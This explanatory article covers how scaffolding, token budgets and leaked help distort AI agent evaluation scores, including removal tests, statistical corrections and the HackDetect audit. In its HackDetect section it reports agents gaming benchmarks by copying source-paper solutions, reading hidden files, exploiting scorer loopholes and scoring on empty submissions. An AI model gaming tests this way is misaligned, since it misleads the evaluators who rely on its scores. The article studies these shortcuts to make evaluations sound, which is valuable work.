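A user can easily give an agent more tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, raising the budget from 2 million to 50 million tokens adds about 23 points for up to 25 times the cost.

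Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates time horizons on cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens, so the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

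No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview's performance on AISI's networks was still improving at 100 million tokens.

A larger token budget helps much less in some other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, up to | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
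|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets were already large. That fits METR's finding that quadrupling Claude Code's budget made little difference. HealthBench scores barely changed even with hundreds of times as many tokens, so a low budget doesn't always lead to underestimated ability. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

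### Who could reproduce the help?

An evaluator who works hard to raise a score may give the agent help that no attacker would have, which is also privileged scaffolding. Evaluators can check for this by asking who could reproduce the help and what resources they would need. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a bound on what a model will do in a particular deployment setting, so evaluators already need to decide which users they are worried about.

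Much of the help described above is cheap and public. Anyone can install Palisade's hacking tools or use Codex. An attempt with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Customers can also turn on the two memory settings that raised OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

Mythos Preview's runs on ExploitBench cost more but were still affordable. At $204 each, 123 runs cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws the model fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 for the first working attack on such a flaw. Access was a bigger barrier than money, because Anthropic shared the model only with partners. The result describes what those partners, or anyone who stole the model, could have done in May 2026, but it was only a forecast of what others might do later.

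Feedback that is privileged in one test can be realistic in another. In one version of its experiment, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* told models whether each answer was correct and let them try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, the further attempts added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone with a real research question has no answer key, so the larger gain is weak evidence of how models perform in ordinary use. An attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, so the same feedback is reasonable in a hacking test.

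Expert help is harder to reproduce. If a specialist chooses among the agent's proposed actions, as in DeepMind's best-of-N method, the result applies directly only to attackers who also have a specialist.

The token budget determines whether a risk evaluation shows what a well-funded group could do or what people with little money could do. As tokens get cheaper, people with little money can afford budgets that only well-funded groups could before, so a budget that was generous when a model came out may be too small a year later.

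## Detecting the help and correcting the score

An evaluator should first write down the claim, including who will use the agent, for which tasks, and with what information, tools and budget. For example, "The agent can fix newly reported bugs in this company's software overnight, with no developer to help it" is specific enough to check, unlike "The agent can fix bugs."

### Listing the help

The next step is to list everything the agent sees, can do, remembers and is told in the test, with the deployment conditions alongside. For the overnight bug fixer, part of the list might look like this:

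| | In the test | In the company's use | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees | The code, and the names of the files to change | The code | The file names are privileged |
| Can do | Edit files and run commands, with no internet | The same, and look up documentation | The test withholds documentation |
| Remembers | Nothing from earlier bugs | Its notes on earlier bugs | The test withholds the notes |
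| Is told | Which hidden grading tests fail, with error messages | Which existing tests fail | The grading results are privileged |

This test could overstate or understate the agent's ability, and the list alone isn't enough to determine which. But the evaluator can use the list to decide what to change in later experiments.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a similar list, the Harness Card, which covers execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. The card describes only the test, so an evaluator looking for privileged help would have to add a column for deployment.

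Some help is easy to miss because nobody wrote it down. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that an agent supplied with τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, had real test tasks among the worked examples in its prompt. This was discovered only after the runs had been paid for. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in late 2025 that it had been running SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of SWE-bench tasks, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this from their transcripts, not from the benchmark's documentation. An evaluator should therefore read the actual prompts and some transcripts before trusting any list of the help provided.

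### Removing one thing, then several

A removal test runs the same tasks with and without one piece of help and keeps everything else the same, which can be hard to do. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), a long prompt describing how a specialist works lowered agents' success on 60 problems from 56.7% to 46.7%. The software resent the prompt on every turn, which used up tokens, and agents with the prompt hit a token or time limit in 88 of 180 attempts, compared with 61 without it. Among the attempts in the first run that finished within the limits, success rates were almost identical with and without the prompt. The prompt may have lowered success mostly by using up the budget, though it also affected which attempts finished.

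Extra text can change how a model works regardless of its content, so a good control is the same kind of help with the wrong information. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models maths problems with a roadmap of the intermediate steps. They tested Qwen3-8B on 38 competition problems it had failed without help, counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. The model solved 17 with the right roadmap, 5 with a roadmap for a different problem, and 5 with generic advice to break the problem down. Most of the benefit evidently came from information about the particular problem.

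Removing one kind of help at a time can miss help that overlaps. Suppose the bug-fixing agent solves 60 of 100 bugs with both the file names and the grading results, 58 without the file names, 57 without the grading results, and 35 without either. Removing only one makes little difference because the error messages in the grading results mention the same files. An evaluator who added up the separate losses would conclude that the help accounts for 5 of the solved bugs instead of 25.

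In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-review. On maths problems, a small Llama model scored 22% with tools alone, 43% with tools, reasoning and self-review, and 24% with all five. On questions that required combining several facts, adding self-review to tools lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score but raised the 70-billion-parameter model's. The samples were small and the models are old, and interactions between components don't always matter much. For the smaller model on the fact-combining questions, the sum of the components' separate effects explained 92% of the variation between combinations.

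Each extra kind of help doubles the number of combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) reports running only 8 of the 16 combinations of four components, chosen to separate each component's own effect from the effects of pairs. Such a design can't always identify which pair causes an interaction, so the evaluator may have to test a suspicious pair directly. If the budget allows only one extra run, that run should remove all the privileged help at once to measure the total gap.

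### New tasks, empty cases and scripts

A scaffold can contain knowledge of the test tasks that no list will reveal, such as a rule that happens to suit them. Evaluators can check for this by freezing the scaffold and trying it on tasks its designers haven't seen, as ARC Prize did with the Duke harness. Sometimes they only need to rearrange the old tasks. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a program had to work out which variables in a dataset caused which others. The dataset listed causes before their effects, and using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, but shuffling the variables removes this clue.

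If the task is to find something, the test also needs cases where there is nothing to find, such as the repaired code that exposed false alarms in the AISLE dispute. Otherwise, the agent can safely assume that a target exists. These cases need their own score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows why with τ-bench, where an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Those tasks were deliberately impossible, and the scorer checked only that the agent had left the database unchanged. Separate scores would have shown that the do-nothing agent failed every task that could be done.

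The last check is to give the same help to a script with no language model. In the record-downloading test described earlier, such a script scored almost as well as two frontier models. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), in which agents try to improve published scientific models, includes a baseline that only tunes a model's settings. An agent that can't beat that baseline gives no evidence that it found a better method. If a script scores high, the help is nearly enough by itself. The help may still complete much of the task for an agent even when the script scores low.

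### A paired comparison on 100 bugs

The evaluator now runs the bug fixer on 100 bugs with both kinds of privileged help, and again on the same bugs with neither.

| | Fixed without help | Not fixed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed with help | 33 | 27 |
| Not fixed with help | 2 | 38 |

The agent fixes 60 bugs with the help and 35 without it. The 71 bugs with the same result both times cancel out, so the gap depends on the other 29:

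gap = (27 − 2) / 100 = 0.25

standard error = √(27 + 2 − (27 − 2)² / 100) / 100 = √22.75 / 100 ≈ 0.048

95% interval = 0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.048 ≈ 0.16 to 0.34

The help therefore adds 25 percentage points, with an interval of about 16 to 34. If the evaluator had used a different set of 100 bugs for each condition and got the same two scores, the interval would have been about 12 to 38. Using the same bugs narrows the interval because a very easy or very hard bug usually gives the same result with and without the help.

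Repeating the runs narrows the interval further, since the same agent may fix a bug on one attempt and not the next. In *Scientific Agents*, the specialist prompt lowered the score by 11.7, 18.3 and 0 points in three comparisons on the same 60 problems. The average loss was 10 points, with an interval of 3.3 to 16.7. Someone who had run only the third comparison would have concluded that the prompt had no effect.

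### Three ways to correct the score

The best correction is to rerun the test under deployment conditions and report that score. For the bug fixer, this means removing the file names and grading results and adding the documentation and notes, so the result could be higher than 35%. A rerun requires no assumptions about how the stages of a task interact, but it still relies on the test bugs resembling the company's real ones and on the scorer being accurate.

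If the evaluator can't reproduce the deployment conditions, the next best option is to measure a floor and a ceiling. The agent gets the poorer of the two entries in each row of the list for the floor, and the richer one for the ceiling. The 35% is a floor, but the 60% isn't quite a ceiling because the agent still had no documentation or notes. Using these as bounds assumes that more help never hurts, and the two bugs that the agent fixed only without help are weak evidence against this.

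When evidence is missing, the score can also be a range. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a rule that Gao and Zhou proposed for such cases. If P of N runs clearly succeeded and another U are uncertain, the score lies between P/N and (P + U)/N. With 35 clear successes in 100 runs and another 10 in which the agent may have used a leaked answer, the range is 35% to 45%.

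The third option is to estimate the score from stage rates, which takes little work but needs the strongest assumptions. Suppose the agent's own search locates the right files for 50 of the 100 bugs. Multiplying that 50% rate by the 60% score with help gives an estimate of 30%. It is better to count how many of those 50 bugs the agent fixed in the run with help. If it fixed 32, the estimate is 32% of the full 100. This method accounts for the possibility that bugs that are easy to locate may also be easy to fix, but it still leaves out any bugs the agent could fix without finding the expected files.

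Stage rates can overstate or understate success on the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme case in which success at every stage depends on the same chance event. If an agent passes each of two stages 20% of the time, the product rule predicts 4% for the whole task, but if the same runs pass both stages, the true figure is 20%. Testing each stage separately can't reveal this dependence.

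Wang and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction. On 33–48% of their problems, depending on the model, the model could solve every tested step separately but never the whole problem, even when given the roadmap and the answers to those steps. The share would be lower on ordinary problems, because they selected problems on which one model showed this pattern and counted a step as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. The tests also left out the final step, which combines the earlier results, so part of the discrepancy may come from that step.

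### Why a correction doesn't transfer between models

Suppose a second model fixes 80 of the 100 bugs with help. Subtracting the first model's 25 points would give an unaided score of 55%, while scaling by the first model's ratio, 35/60, would give 47%. Neither estimate is well supported, because the first model's results don't show how well the second one finds files.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* includes an experiment that shows how correcting one model's score by another model's gain can go wrong. On 100 coding tasks, moving from a minimal harness to a full one raised GPT-5.4's score from 55.0% to 63.5% and GLM-5.1's from 52.5% to 65.5%. Subtracting GPT-5.4's gain of 8.5 points from GLM-5.1's full-harness score would give an estimate of 57.0% for GLM-5.1 in the minimal harness, wrongly putting it ahead of GPT-5.4. Each model had only two runs per harness,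 so differences of a few points could be chance.

The same problem affects corrections for scoring errors. Chen found that a harness for τ-bench graded agents against a database that still contained the correct solution from an earlier scoring step. Fixing this lowered overall success from 94.3% to 65.5%. But the drop for individual agents ranged from 24 to 34 points, and a different agent came first.

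Scaffolding sometimes helps different models by similar amounts. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), adding specialised subagents to a coding harness raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 5.9 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 4.5. A correction measured on one model may be roughly right for a similar model, but the evaluator has to test the second model to know.

### HackDetect

Removal tests work for help the evaluator knows about. HackDetect, which Shao and colleagues published in July 2026, looks for unintended help by searching the records of finished runs for the three steps described earlier: expose, exploit and mislead.

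The audit first determines what the task allowed and what it was supposed to withhold. Software then picks out events that might matter, such as an agent opening a hidden file. A language model judges whether each event involved a real shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether it earned credit. The software then checks the cited evidence against the original records. If an agent reads a hidden file but doesn't use it in its answer, the run doesn't count as misleading.

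When a fair comparison exists, the audit also measures how much the shortcut inflated the score:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

Here S_exploit is the score with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. S_intended can come from a removal test, a matched baseline or a rerun after a repair. If S_intended is unavailable, the audit reports the shortcut but no gap between the two scores.

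Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and found problems in 431, or 18%. Of these, 331 came from Frontier Science, a set of research questions for which agents often found the source paper and copied its solution. The 18% doesn't show how common such problems are, because the Frontier Science sample included only runs that had passed and five other samples consisted of runs that already looked suspicious. In a check against 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, the audit flagged 29 of 38 copied solutions and 2 of 12 genuine ones.

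Five cases had a comparison score. All the gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Shortcut | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | Full marks for an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | Loophole in the scoring system | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Feedback that revealed the target | 0.835 |
| Finding causes in data | Causes listed before their effects | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | Source papers that contained the solutions | 0.447 |

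These are individual cases, so the gaps shouldn't be treated as typical. The Frontier Science figure also matches the difference between the average score of runs that closely followed the source paper (0.850) and that of the remaining runs (0.403). If it was calculated this way, it compares agents that copied with agents that didn't. Blocking access to the papers and rerunning the tasks would be a cleaner test.

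The same gap formula applies to help given on purpose, with S_intended as the score under deployment conditions. It still requires a real comparison score, and evaluators still need to check whether the agent used the help. If the bug fixer ignored the file names in most of its runs, removing them would probably change its score very little.

The detection method doesn't work for supplied help, because an agent that uses the file names it was given breaks none of the benchmark's rules. An evaluator would have to judge runs against the deployment conditions instead, which could also clear some of the runs that HackDetect flags. In one task, an agent had to find an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order, and it submitted a published one. That makes the score misleading if it is supposed to measure discovery, but an engineer who needed a sorting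 network would be happy with the result.

### When the scorer is wrong about failures

HackDetect checks only for inflated scores. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for the opposite error by re-examining 150 runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 15.3% of these verdicts wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had succeeded but the scorer had rejected its answer, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently checked 104 of them. Because the researchers didn't examine any runs marked as successes, the audit can't show whether the benchmarks' overall scores were too low.

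Errors like these also affect a removal test. If 10.7% of the bug fixer's recorded failures in each condition were actually successes, the true scores would be about 64% with help and 42% without. The gap would fall from 25 points to 22, because the condition without help has more failures to correct.

### What to report

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu et al., 2025) covers whether a task requires the intended ability, whether the scorer detects success, and how researchers report the results. For reporting, it recommends naming the ability, estimating the effect of known flaws, giving statistical uncertainty and including baselines. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks, and none met every reporting item. The checklist's items on tools cover software versions, availability and usage limits, so a benchmark could satisfy them all with tools that no real user would have. Evaluators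 should therefore add deployment conditions to the checklist.

According to NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, a solution can count as cheating even if the model broke no stated rule, because it depends on what the evaluator intended. Evaluators therefore need to make their intentions clear. CAISI recommends stating only the rules they will enforce, documenting settings such as internet access, and publishing transcripts or at least the configuration. CAISI also relaxed an overly strict rule in a test of attacks on known flaws, where it had forbidden agents to look up any further information about the flaw. Agents may now download the target's source code, as human researchers often do, but may not look up detailed analyses or attack code.

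The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports cost alongside accuracy, which makes it easier to notice when a higher score comes from a bigger budget. The bug fixer fixed 35 of 100 bugs without the file names and grading results and 60 with them, a difference of 25 points (95% interval 16 to 34). It had one attempt per bug in each condition and no internet access or earlier notes. A report of these results should also give the cost and the token limit.

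### Cost and comparability

Running every task twice roughly doubles the cost of an evaluation. For many tests the added cost is small. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* carried out 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 each, so 100 more at that price would cost under $200. At the $204 per run that Claude Mythos Preview averaged on ExploitBench, 100 more would cost about $20,000. The leaderboard's researchers skipped one combination of model and benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

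A smaller sample is often enough to detect a large gap. With the same proportions as in the bug example, 25 bugs would give a margin of error of about 19 points either way, just enough to distinguish a 25-point gap from zero. Ruling out a gap of more than a few points would take several hundred bugs. An evaluator with little money can start with a small sample and pay for a larger one only if a more precise estimate would change a decision.

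Some evaluators also worry that changing the scaffold makes models impossible to compare. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* accepts two designs. The first runs every model on the same disclosed harness, which gives a clean ranking that may hold only for that harness. The second varies both the model and the harness. Its smallest version tests two models on two harnesses, and the four scores show whether the ranking changes with the harness. Leaderboard operators can therefore keep their standard scaffold for continuity and publish a second score alongside it, measured under deployment conditions.
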